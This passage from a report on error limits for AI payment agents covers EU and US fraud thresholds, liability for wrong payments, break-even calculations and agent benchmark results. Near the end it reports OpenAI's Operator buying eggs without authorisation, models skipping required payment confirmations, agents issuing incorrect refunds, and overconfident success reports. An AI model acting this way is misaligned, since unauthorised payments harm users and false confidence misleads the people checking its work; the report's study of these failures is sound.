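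The regulation also specifies what happens when a provider exceeds a limit. Suppose a provider has been skipping authentication for card payments up to €250, and its fraud rate rises to 0.07%. It must immediately report this to its supervisor and explain how it will lower the rate. After two consecutive quarters above 0.06%, it must stop using the exemption for payments over €100. Smaller payments can still skip authentication, because 0.07% is below their 0.13% limit. The provider can resume after one quarter at or below 0.06%, once it has given the supervisor evidence of the improvement. A firm could treat an agent the same way, by requiring human approval for larger payments after two bad quarters and dropping the requirement after a good one.

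Fraud on remote card payments averaged 0.091% by value in 2024, so under these limits a provider with an average rate could skip authentication only for payments up to €100. Remote card payments that providers exempted from authentication as low-risk had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09%, about the same as remote card payments in general. Providers have an incentive to choose exemptions carefully because they are liable for unauthorised payments when they use one.

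The scheme's weakness for agents is its definition of fraud. Under the EBA's *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, providers count payments that a criminal makes without authorisation and payments that a criminal tricks the customer into making. They exclude "friendly fraud", in which customers falsely deny making their own purchases. An honest mistake by an authorised agent seems to fit neither of the types they count. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood give the example of a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. A shopper who had to approve the amount on a phone would probably notice. A provider that skips authentication because its fraud rate is low removes a check that could have caught the mistake, even though the fraud rate does not include such mistakes.

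Business payments often avoid these limits. A provider can skip authentication for companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems, if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are secure enough. This exemption has no maximum payment and doesn't require a particular fraud rate. Providers use it more than any other exemption for remote credit transfers, and fraud on those transfers is about 0.0001% by value, or €1 in every million. The café chain's invoice agent would more likely pay this way than under the €500 limit.

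### What the new EU payment regulation changes

The EU is replacing the law behind these limits with a new Payment Services Regulation. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, published the final compromise text on 23 April 2026 (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*). It formally adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but the European Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be autumn 2028 even if it is published before the end of 2026.

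The April text from the Council of the EU (2026) still lets providers skip authentication for low-risk payments, under conditions that the EBA will set. The EBA has a year after the regulation enters into force to draft new technical standards, including the method for calculating fraud rates. It can base exemptions on fraud risk, the amount, how often a payment recurs, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. The consumer criterion is new, and *PSD3 and PSR*, a guide from the law firm A&L Goodbody, raises the possibility of different thresholds for consumers and businesses. The current percentages could therefore change before many agents operate under them.

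Two other parts of the text protect more directly against an agent's mistakes. Providers must let customers set a maximum payment, per transaction or over a period, and must refuse any order that exceeds it. If a customer raises the limit remotely, the increase takes effect after four hours unless the customer has changed or opted out of the delay. With a limit of €10,000, an agent that misread €4,200 as €42,000 could not complete the payment.

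The other part concerns the payee's name. *Payments in 2027* (Ines, 2026) describes how banks in the euro area already compare the name on a credit transfer with the name on the receiving account and warn the payer if they don't match. Under the new text, businesses that submit payments through automated channels can opt out of this check, or agree that the bank will carry out payments without asking again when the name almost matches. Both options suit a company that sends thousands of payments at a time, but they weaken the protection against paying a company with a similar name. A business that uses an agent has good reason to keep the check and to hold every near match for a person to review.

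### Return and dispute limits in the US and on card networks

Nacha writes the rules for the US ACH network, which carries payroll, bills and other payments between bank accounts. Its numerical limits apply to debits, in which a business takes money from a customer's account, and cap the share that the customer's bank sends back. Visa and Mastercard set limits for merchants based mainly on chargebacks, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it.

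| Limit | What counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nacha, unauthorised | Debits the customer says they did not authorise | 0.5% | The bank must get the business back under the limit or risk fines |
| Nacha, administrative | Debits to closed, missing or invalid accounts | 3% | Nacha may open an inquiry |
| Nacha, overall | All returned debits, including those with insufficient funds | 15% | Nacha may open an inquiry |
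| Visa, merchants | Fraud reports plus disputes on remote payments | 1.5%, with at least 1,500 cases a month | Fees |
| Mastercard, merchants | Chargebacks | 1.5%, with at least 100 a month; a higher tier starts at 3% and 300 | Fines that rise over time |

The Visa figure is the one Visa announced for the US and the EU from April 2026, down from 2.2%. Visa counts fraud reports and disputes together, so a single purchase can count twice. Ines reports that Mastercard plans to combine fraud and other disputes in a similar way from April 2027, in a programme called GMAP. Ines could not find Mastercard's own document, so this information comes from payment providers.

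Visa's limit is more than ten times the loosest EU fraud limit, although Visa's is based on the number of transactions and the EU's on their value. The limits also have different purposes. Visa uses its limit to find merchants that cause serious trouble, while the EU uses its limits to decide which providers can drop a safeguard. The EU's purpose is closer to deciding when a firm can stop reviewing each payment an agent makes. A threshold for penalising bad merchants would be far too lenient for that decision.

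A merchant with 50 sales and one chargeback has a rate of 2%, but one chargeback is weak evidence about the merchant. Visa and Mastercard therefore set minimum numbers of cases and ignore totals below them. The café chain, with 1,000 invoices a month, could not reach a minimum of 1,500 disputes even if every payment were wrong.

Nacha's administrative limit is the closest of these to a limit on honest mistakes, because mistyped account numbers count toward it. It is still a poor guide for supplier payments because it covers debits, and firms usually pay suppliers by credit. It would also miss the most expensive errors, because a payment to the wrong company's valid account is not returned. Nacha's newer rules, scheduled to take effect in stages during 2026, cover credits and require businesses to have procedures for spotting payments that result from fraud, but they set no maximum error rate.

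Card disputes also include some honest mistakes, since a cardholder can dispute a duplicate charge or goods that differ from the description. These disputes count against the merchant, while the developer of a shopper's agent has no comparable rate to keep down. If the agent orders the wrong size and the shopper disputes the charge, the merchant's dispute rate rises even though the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

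### How often existing payments go wrong

For fraud, the EBA's report gives actual rates for 2024 that a firm can compare with the limits:

| Type of payment | Fraud by value | Fraud by number |
|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| Direct debits | 0.001% | 0.0004% |
| All card payments | 0.033% | 0.015% |
| Remote card payments | 0.091% | 0.068% |
| In-person card payments | 0.007% | 0.003% |
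| Cash withdrawals | 0.010% | 0.005% |
| Electronic money | 0.018% | 0.011% |

In several rows, measuring the rate by value instead of by number changes it by a factor of about two, sometimes upward and sometimes downward. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, about twice the average card payment, so the rate by value is higher. The average fraudulent credit transfer was €2,155, less than half the average credit transfer, so the rate by value is lower. An error limit for agents would need to specify which measure it uses, or a firm could pick whichever made the agent look better.

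These rates are for a system with many safeguards, and they still correspond to €4.2 billion of fraud in a year. They are residual rates in this report's terms because they exclude attempts that banks blocked. They also depend on what banks and customers notice and report.

Ordinary mistakes appear to be far more common. In benchmarking surveys of finance departments, duplicate and other incorrect supplier payments commonly make up roughly 0.8% to 2% of the money paid out. The US federal government reported about $162 billion of improper payments for fiscal year 2024, or around 4% of spending in the programmes that produced estimates. Trained people who key data by hand typically get a few fields per thousand wrong. If a clerk gets 0.3% of fields wrong and each invoice has five important fields, about 1.5% of invoices will contain an error (1 − 0.997⁵), assuming errors are independent.

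These figures all suggest that many organisations tolerate error rates of around 1%, which is hundreds of times the EU fraud rate for credit transfers. But none of them is a precise benchmark for an agent. Surveyed firms define a wrong payment differently, and some recover most of the money. The government figure includes payments to ineligible people and payments without enough paperwork to show whether they were correct. The keying figure is a raw rate, before anyone checks the entry against the invoice.

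This makes fraud rates a misleading target for an agent's honest mistakes. A firm that demanded an error rate of 0.001% from its agent because banks achieve that rate for fraud would be setting a standard that its own staff have probably never come close to. A firm whose staff wrongly pay 1% of invoices also should not assume that the same rate is acceptable from an agent, because staff may mostly make cheap mistakes that suppliers correct, and an agent may make different ones. The most useful baseline is the firm's own record from the year before it introduced the agent, with errors sorted by type and cost.

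### Who bears the loss

The cost of an error to a firm depends on whether it can make somebody else pay. In the US, a federal rule called Regulation E gives consumers fairly strong protection for electronic transfers from bank accounts. If a consumer reports an error within 60 days of the statement that shows it, the bank must investigate, usually within 10 business days. The bank can take up to 45 days if it credits the money to the consumer's account in the meantime. Errors include unauthorised transfers and transfers the bank carries out incorrectly.

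An agent's mistake may be neither a bank error nor an unauthorised transfer. If an agent instructs a bank to send $420 instead of $42, the bank has followed its instruction correctly. And a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access to the account, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The rule was written with people in mind, so it is unclear how a court would treat a software agent with the customer's login, but a bank would have grounds to argue that the customer should bear the loss.

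Regulation E does not protect businesses, so the café chain would depend on its state's commercial code. Under New York's version, for example, a business can be liable for the loss from a misdirected payment.

Another US law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, covers the purchase itself. According to Stern and Greenwood, it lets customers reverse an automated transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. The law is in force in 49 states, and a contract cannot remove this right. Stern and Greenwood advise companies that offer shopping agents to let customers review and correct an order before it becomes final, because a customer who had that chance and did not use it has arguably accepted the order.

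The provision may be narrower than that for agents that buy. It covers errors that individuals make when dealing with another party's electronic agent. A shopper who types 100 instead of 1 when ordering mugs through a store's bot fits this wording well, if they report the mistake promptly, return the mugs and have not benefited from them. If the shopper's own agent orders 100 mugs from an ordinary website, the error is the agent's, and the store may have no agent at all. The provision also protects only individuals, so the café chain could not use it. Stern and Greenwood themselves call the practical effects largely untested.

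A buyer could otherwise rely on the general law of mistake. A court can release one party from a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect on that party, and was not a risk that the party had accepted. The other party must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or the contract must be too unfair to enforce. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had mentioned the Texas conference in a booking note. A court could also decide that anyone who uses an agent has accepted the risk, because agents are known to make mistakes.

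In the EU, liability for a misdirected payment depends largely on the account number in the order. Under the new regulation, as under current law, a bank that sends the money to that account has carried out the payment correctly, even if the customer supplied the wrong number. The bank must still make reasonable efforts to recover the money, and it can charge for this if the contract allows. It is liable for its own mistakes, such as failing to carry out an order or carrying it out incorrectly. If an agent copies the wrong account number from an invoice, the agent's owner therefore initially bears the loss.

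Different rules could apply if a licensed payment initiation provider, a company that places payment orders for customers, ran the agent. The new text prohibits such a provider from changing the amount or the payee, and has a separate liability rule for when the provider supplies an incorrect account number. An agent that misread an invoice could put the provider in breach. Most agents that only fill in a payment form for their owners would presumably fall outside these rules.

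Customers also bear much of the loss from fraud, despite their legal protection. In 2024, they bore about 85% of the losses on credit transfers, compared with 38% on cards. This is probably because criminals tricked the payer into sending the money in 74% of transfer fraud by value, and payments that customers send themselves are harder to reverse. The new EU regulation will require refunds when a criminal impersonates the customer's payment provider, but this would not cover an agent that pays a forged invoice from a supposed packaging supplier.

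Regulators have not yet settled how these rules apply to agents. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) list liability among the unresolved questions in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an April note for the International Monetary Fund. They describe new technical standards for agent payments, including Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, but do not recommend specific regulation. In their framework, an agent can interpret what the buyer wants and choose a product, while fixed rules control authorisation and settlement. They see the main danger as letting a model make irreversible payments without those rules.

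Until courts or regulators decide, contracts will determine who bears many of these losses. Stern and Greenwood found that many language model providers place much of the liability on the company that builds an agent with the model, sometimes with no cap on certain claims. That company has an incentive to pass the risk on to its customers, so the café chain should check whether its agreement covers wrong payments, and up to what amount, before it counts on the vendor to share the cost.

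## Calculating an error limit for each kind of transaction

Once a firm knows which losses it will have to bear, it can work out how many errors it can afford. The simplest calculation needs two figures for each kind of transaction: how much the firm saves by using the agent, and how much an error costs.

### Expected loss and the break-even rate

Errors in different severity classes have different costs, so the expected loss per transaction is a sum over the classes:

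expected loss = Σₖ pₖ · cₖ

Here pₖ is the residual error rate for class k and cₖ is the net cost of one error in that class. Net cost includes the money the firm fails to recover, the staff time spent correcting the error, and any fees or lost business. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) uses a similar quantity to choose between language models, the "price of error", which is the amount an organisation would pay to avoid one mistake.

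They estimate the expected malpractice cost of a medical misdiagnosis by multiplying the average payout, about $500,000, by the chance that a misdiagnosis leads to a claim, about 1 in 1,500. This gives $333, but they also state a figure of about $1,000, so the estimate is rough.

The same method works for supplier payments. Suppose the average invoice is $4,200, and one wrong payment in five goes to a stranger. If the firm recovers a third of that money, each of those errors costs $2,800. The other four are duplicates and overpayments that suppliers refund, and each costs $50 in staff time. The average net cost of an error is then $600 (0.2 × $2,800 + 0.8 × $50).

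An agent breaks even when its expected loss equals its saving:

break-even error rate = saving per transaction ÷ net cost per error

The firm has to subtract all the agent's costs, including supervision, from the saving. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a task to an AI system, pays to check the result, and pays again to redo the task after finding an error. If an agent saves $3 per invoice and a person paid $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each one, only $1 of the saving is left. If each error costs $600, the $2 check pays for itself only if it prevents at least one error in every 300 invoices.

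A $3 saving on an invoice is plausible. Bartolini (2026), in *AP in 2026*, surveyed 194 finance and purchasing managers and found that processing an invoice costs $9.90 on average. According to Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026), the best-performing fifth of firms spend 79% less per invoice than the rest. Some gap is inevitable because Ardent Partners picks that group partly for its low costs. Neither survey measures what an agent saves.

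### Three worked cases

Every saving and error cost in this table is an assumption, and a firm should replace them with its own figures:

| Transaction | Assumed saving | Assumed net cost of an error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive-through order | $0.30 | $6 | 5% |
| Online purchase, returnable | $2 | $15 | 13% |
| Online purchase, non-refundable ticket | $2 | $400 | 0.5% |
| Supplier invoice | $3 | $600 | 0.5% |

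The $6 cost of a wrong drive-through order might consist of $2 to remake the food and $4 in lost business. The $4 would be right if one customer in 50 stopped coming after a wrong order and each was worth $200 in profit. If one in 20 stopped coming, an error would cost $12 and the break-even rate would be 2.5%. A restaurant can easily measure the cost of the food, but the limit depends more on how many customers stop coming, which is much harder to measure.

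If the same agent made both online purchases for the same shopper with an error rate of 5%, it would lose an average of $0.75 on each returnable purchase, which still leaves most of the $2 saving. On each ticket purchase it would lose an average of $20, ten times the saving. The price of the item matters less than whether the shopper can return it, so a $400 coat with free returns belongs with the cheap purchases.

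Error limits should therefore apply to a kind of transaction, not to a model. Insurers would face the same issue when setting premiums. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates an insurer that charges every customer of an agent product the same premium. Low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000.

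For the supplier invoice, an error rate of 0.5% would leave the firm no better off. A company with 10,000 invoices a month would save $30,000 on processing and lose $30,000 on 50 wrong payments. If it is willing to lose only a tenth of its saving, the limit is ten times stricter:

0.1 × $3 ÷ $600 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

That is one wrong payment in 2,000, or five a month at a cost of $3,000.

The choice of a tenth is a judgement, but there is good reason to stay well below break-even. The firm knows its processing costs fairly well but can only guess at the cost of errors it hasn't made yet. If an error costs $1,800 instead of $600, an agent at the 0.05% limit loses $0.90 per invoice to errors and is still worthwhile. An agent with an error rate of 0.4%, which looked profitable at $600 per error, would lose $7.20 per invoice to errors.

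The 0.05% limit also depends on only one wrong payment in five going to a stranger. If half did, the average error would cost $1,425, and an agent at the limit would lose $0.71 per invoice instead of $0.30. The firm can avoid this problem by setting a separate limit for each kind of error. It could allow 0.01% for wrong payments to strangers, which would cost $0.28 per invoice, and 0.04% for errors that suppliers refund, which would cost $0.02. Doubling the second limit would add $0.02 per invoice.

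At these error costs, a firm has little reason to save money on the model. Preventing one more $600 error in every 10,000 invoices is worth six cents per invoice. Zellinger and Thomson used difficult mathematics questions to compare reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with cheaper models that answer directly. Leaving aside the extra waiting time, the reasoning models were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent.

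### A second limit, for repeated errors

Suppose a produce supplier sends ten invoices a day to a restaurant group, and the agent misreads the supplier's new bank details. If nobody notices for 30 days, 300 payments go to the wrong account. At a loss of $600 per payment, the total is $180,000, which is six months of savings for a company with 10,000 invoices a month. The loss per payment could well be higher because all 300 payments went to a stranger. At $2,800 each, the total would be $840,000.

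An agent could make this mistake and still meet the 0.05% limit. If it made the mistake once in five years and made no other errors, 300 of its 600,000 payments would be wrong, which is exactly 0.05%, and all 300 would fall in one of the 60 months.

Independent errors are much easier for a business to absorb. At 0.05%, a company with 10,000 invoices would expect five a month and would see more than ten in only about one month in 70. Xu and colleagues give a formula for what happens when a shared fault can affect many transactions at once. As the number of transactions grows, the variance of the average loss per transaction approaches

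q(1 − q)(S − N)²

where q is the probability of the shared fault, S is the average loss per transaction when it occurs, and N is the average loss when it doesn't. The number of transactions does not appear in the formula, so a larger volume does not average the risk away.

In the bank details example, q is 1/60 for any given month, S is $18 per invoice and N is zero. The average loss is therefore $0.30 per invoice, with a standard deviation of about $2.30. If the same number of errors occurred independently, the average loss would be the same, but the standard deviation would be about $0.13.

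Conventional software has already caused losses of this kind. On Christmas Day 2021, a scheduling fault at Santander's UK bank duplicated 75,000 payments worth £130 million (Harty, 2021, *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day*). In 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital installed new code incorrectly, and its system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US securities regulator (SEC, 2013). Another internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

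A firm therefore needs a second limit, on how much it can lose before somebody notices a repeated error:

payments affected per day × days until detection × net cost per error ≤ largest acceptable loss from one fault

Suppose the restaurant group is willing to lose one month's saving, $30,000. At $2,800 per error, it can afford ten misdirected payments. The produce supplier sends ten invoices a day, so the group would have to find the mistake within a day, and the supplier might take a month to complain about missing money. A practical alternative is to cap the total sent to any new or changed account until the supplier confirms receiving a payment. At ten payments of $4,200 each, the cap would be $42,000.

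US stockbrokers already have to work within a similar limit. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires controls that prevent orders from exceeding pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The SEC found that Knight's controls could not do this for the firm as a whole.

A cap for each account would similarly miss a fault that affected every supplier a little. If the agent started to duplicate every payment, and each duplicate cost $50 to correct, the restaurant group would reach its $30,000 limit after 600 payments, in little more than a working day. The SEC also criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its system with the orders coming in. The equivalent for payments is to compare each day's payments with the approved invoices before the next day's payments go out.

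Low-value transactions need the second limit too. If a menu update made an agent enter the wrong item 20 times at each of 500 restaurants in one morning, the errors would cost $60,000, which would cancel the savings from 200,000 orders.

### No worse than the people it replaces

Many managers would probably prefer a simpler rule, that the agent must do at least as well as the staff who did the job before. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two versions of this rule that regulators of automated driving use. "Positive risk balance" requires an automated vehicle to present a lower risk of injury and death than a modern vehicle with a human driver. GAMAB, a French abbreviation, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces.

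Payment agents should be compared with staff on the cost of their errors, not on their error rates. If staff get 1% of invoices wrong and each mistake costs $100 on average, they lose $1 per invoice. An agent that gets 1% wrong at $600 per error loses $6 per invoice, and would need an error rate of 0.17% to match the staff. A firm that replaces the staff also stops losing that $1, which adds to the $3 saving and raises the agent's break-even error rate from 0.5% to 0.67%.

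The agent and the staff also have to be compared on the same kind of invoice. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules on automated driving both use human performance as the baseline, but only the EU rules tie the criteria to the conditions the vehicle is designed for. If a finance department gives an agent the routine invoices and keeps the disputed ones for its staff, the agent will look better than it is.

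Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, object to relying on any such overall comparison. They imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many people would reject it. Koopman and Widen would instead require a system to meet a set of constraints, which could include lower overall risk. An agent could similarly make fewer errors than the staff but shift losses onto small suppliers who send handwritten invoices by concentrating its errors on them.

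The objection is weaker for money than for road deaths. Koopman and Widen accept that multiplying probability by severity may be adequate where financial compensation is a morally acceptable remedy. Compensation is such a remedy for most wrong payments, but it would not help a small supplier that went out of business while waiting for its money.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law's test of gross disproportion is stricter than either break-even or the human baseline, because it can require an employer to adopt a measure that costs more than it saves. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), contrasts this with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which an organisation adopts a measure only if the benefits outweigh the costs. HSE has no fixed formula for gross disproportion. A draft of its cost-benefit principles, on the website of the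 pipeline operators' association UKOPA (2004), mentions rules of thumb that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public. HSE (2025) is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles of its risk framework.

Suppose a new check would halve the errors of an agent that already meets the 0.05% limit, saving $1,500 a month on 10,000 invoices. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify paying up to $1,500 a month for the check, while the threefold rule would require the firm to pay up to $4,500. A firm has no obvious reason to spend $3 to protect $1 of its own money, although the case is better when the money belongs to somebody else. For payments, the useful part of the rule is that a firm that has met its limit should still add any check that costs less than the errors it prevents.

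### Zero tolerance for named errors

Some errors seem so basic that a firm may want to ban them outright. Hospitals in England have tried this since 2009 with a list of "never events", such as operating on the wrong part of the body. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* gives a provisional count of 403 never events between April 2025 and March 2026, including 121 cases where staff left an object inside a patient.

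By definition, a never event is wholly preventable because strong barriers against it exist, such as a connector whose shape stops staff from giving a medicine by the wrong route. But NHS England's *Never Events framework* reports that a review found some events on the list had no barrier that strong. In the consultation that followed, 66% of respondents considered the framework unfit for purpose, and many said it encouraged blame.

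A firm can require zero errors of the kinds that software can block, but it needs a numerical limit for the rest. For example, ordinary code can refuse to send payments to accounts outside an approved list. The list itself may contain a misread account number, however, so the firm still needs to limit how often payments go to the wrong account.

There is a stronger case for treating the worst errors separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1%. It treats any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. However, its severity scale is too narrow for payments because it counts a high-severity violation as only four times as bad as a low-severity one. In the invoice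 example, a payment to a stranger costs 56 times as much as a duplicate that the supplier refunds.

### Losses to customers and suppliers

The most serious objection to break-even is that a firm counts only its own losses. If the agent pays a $4,200 invoice 60 days late, the firm might spend $5 handling the complaint, while the supplier might pay $83 in interest on an overdraft at 12% and spend $50 chasing the money. If the agent saves the firm $3 per invoice, the firm would break even with 60% of its invoices paid late. Including the supplier's costs lowers the break-even rate to about 2%.

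Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent's order can affect the vendor, its rivals and the manufacturer, none of whom agreed to let the agent act. The usual remedies are liability and regulation, but liability works only if somebody can trace the harm to its cause. A bad order might result from a misleading web page, the model's reliance on it, and the firm's decision to let the agent buy. Separating these causes requires detailed records of the agent's inputs and actions.

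The firm ends up bearing some of these losses. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a Canadian decision from 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which the airline argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But few suppliers would sue over $133, and a supplier that depends on one large customer may not even complain.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that automating work is getting cheaper while having experts check it is getting more expensive, which pushes firms to use agents without verifying their output. Competition could add to this pressure, because a firm that skips the checks can undercut one that pays for them, at least until the errors become visible.

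To address this valid objection, a firm can keep the formula but define the net cost of an error as the loss to everyone affected, whoever ends up paying. The Zellinger and Thomson estimate for a misdiagnosis, for example, includes only malpractice payouts, so it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

### A sample specification

A usable limit combines several of these rules. The example below is for a company with 10,000 invoices a month. It follows the form of the reliability claim that Zhao proposed for a customer-support model, with additions for payments. The figures come from the assumptions above or are illustrative:

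| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Scope | Invoices up to $10,000 that have a purchase order and come from approved suppliers |
| Unit | One invoice, from its arrival until the payment settles or the firm rejects the invoice |
| Error | A settled payment with the wrong payee or amount, a duplicate, or a payment that nobody authorised |
| Overall limit | 0.05% of invoices (1 in 2,000) after all checks and human review |
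| Severity class 1: payments to strangers | 0.01% |
| Severity class 2: errors that the supplier refunds | 0.04% |
| Late payments | 2%, as a separate limit that includes suppliers' costs |
| Confidence | 95% confidence that the true overall error rate is below 0.05% |
| Exposure | No more than $42,000 to a new or changed account before the supplier confirms a payment |
| Banned by design | Any payment to an account outside the approved list |
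| Escalation | People take over no more than 20% of invoices, and any errors they make count toward the limits |
| Oracle | Staff compare a random sample of invoices with purchase orders, delivery records and supplier statements |
| Conditions | The current mix of suppliers and invoice layouts; honest invoices only, with separate controls for fraud |
| Version | Dated versions of the model, prompts, tools, permissions, fixed checks and oracle |
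| Expiry | After six months, or after a material change to the conditions or any listed version |
| If the agent exceeds a limit | A person approves every payment until the firm has found and fixed the cause |

The 20% limit on escalation is close to current practice. Bartolini found that 19.9% of invoices are exceptions, which need extra attention before payment. The oracle has a version because, as Zhao notes, a change in how people judge the results can change the measured error rate even when the service stays the same.

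The confidence requirement applies only to the overall limit. Few firms could gather enough evidence to confirm an error rate of 0.01% for payments to strangers, so the specification controls losses from those payments mainly through the approved list and the $42,000 cap. The café chain handles only 1,000 invoices a month, so it would need to judge the agent against the overall limit over a much longer period and lower the exposure cap to suit its smaller savings.

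## How often language model agents get transactions wrong

The sample specification allows one wrong payment in 2,000. None of the main published tests is large enough to show that an agent meets such a limit, and their results vary widely. In a simulated payment system, eight models completed all 1,250 of their payment runs correctly. In simulated airline customer service, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, failed about one run in five. The results differ mostly because some tasks were harder and the researchers defined failure differently.

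### Wrong refunds and charges in customer service

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models released from March 2024 to May 2026. Their transaction test was τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or get a refund. The agent can read and edit a database of bookings and must follow the airline's written policy. It passes if the database ends up in the correct state. The paper describes five runs of each of 26 tasks. The group also used GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and calculations.

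Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* give the airline scores for an early model and two recent ones:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs passed | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Runs with no rule violation | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
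| Outcome consistency (1 = same result every time) | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording the request | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Confidence ranking (0.5 = guessing) | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

Rule violations are closer to payment errors than failed runs are, because a run can fail without costing anyone money, for example if the agent refuses a valid request. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the record of each run for unauthorised changes, incorrect charges or refunds, skipped identity checks and exceptions that the policy did not allow. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4% of runs, over 100 times the 0.05% limit in the invoice example. That comparison is harsh because the airline tasks involve awkward policies and a routine invoice usually does not, and GPT-4o can also misjudge a run.

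The samples are very small. GPT-5.5's scores fit 78 runs, or three per task, better than the 130 the paper describes, because its 79.5% pass rate matches 62 passes out of 78 but no whole number of passes out of 130. If so, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five runs and GPT-5.2 in four, so the apparent decline between them is a difference of one run. Even 130 runs without an error would show only that the error rate was probably below about 2.3%.

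Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it passes a task in a share p of its runs, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails a task, and 0 if it passes half the time. Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.761 mainly because it repeatedly failed the same tasks. GPT-5.5's score implies that it got the same result every time on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. Between seven and ten of its 16 failed runs were therefore on tasks it passed on another attempt. A firm that tests an agent only once on each invoice layout could easily miss such failures.

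GPT-5.5 was less consistent on GAIA than on the airline tasks. Princeton University's *Agent* gives it overall consistency scores of 0.61 and 0.84 respectively, which also cover the agent's steps and costs. Buying from unfamiliar websites is more like the GAIA tasks, so an agent that does this could have more variable results than one with a few fixed tools.

To test how agents handle rewording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each request with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, as if typed in a hurry. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several did markedly worse on the reworded GAIA tasks. They suggest that an airline request allows only a few valid actions however the customer words it, whereas a small misreading of a GAIA question can lead to a completely different web search.

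After each run, they also asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. The bottom row of the table shows the chance that a successful run got a higher confidence score than a failed one. GPT-5.5's 0.72 is better than guessing, but it is based on only 16 failures. Nearly all the models were badly overconfident on the airline tasks. For most of them, setting aside the least confident runs improved accuracy no more than setting aside runs at random, so their confidence scores are a poor basis for deciding which payments a person should review.

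Most models scored close to perfect when the researchers made software calls fail at random, but this is limited evidence that they would handle payment failures well. In the published outline of the test software, 20% of calls hit a fault, but the software retries each of these up to three times, so only about 2% of calls return an error to the agent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). These calls also never reach the database, so the test cannot reproduce a duplicate payment caused by a lost confirmation.

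### Skipped confirmations

In February 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's newly launched web-browsing agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator had his logins for grocery delivery services. In under ten minutes it spent $31 on a dozen eggs and their delivery, according to the AI Incident Database's entry for his article. Fowler had asked only for a search, so the purchase was unauthorised.

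OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* had described an agent that hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. That safeguard did not help here because Operator did not get stuck. OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun tightening its confirmation requirements. OpenAI did not say how often this happens, and we cannot calculate an error rate from one incident without knowing how many purchases Operator handled correctly.

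In *Beyond Task Success*, Huang, Chua and Wang (2026) measured a similar error in a simulated payment system, where several agents work together to add payment cards, show saved cards, pay for a shopping cart and reject irrelevant messages. Huang also works at Mastercard. The researchers used an existing set of 1,000 requests, with 250 of each kind, and ran every request five times with each of 18 models, for 90,000 runs in total.

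The agents are supposed to ask the user for explicit confirmation before any money moves. Ten of the 18 models sometimes skipped this step when the request was direct, such as "Process my payment". The usual success measure did not detect the problem because the payment still went through correctly. Huang and colleagues found it by comparing the order in which the agents handed off work with the order the designers intended.

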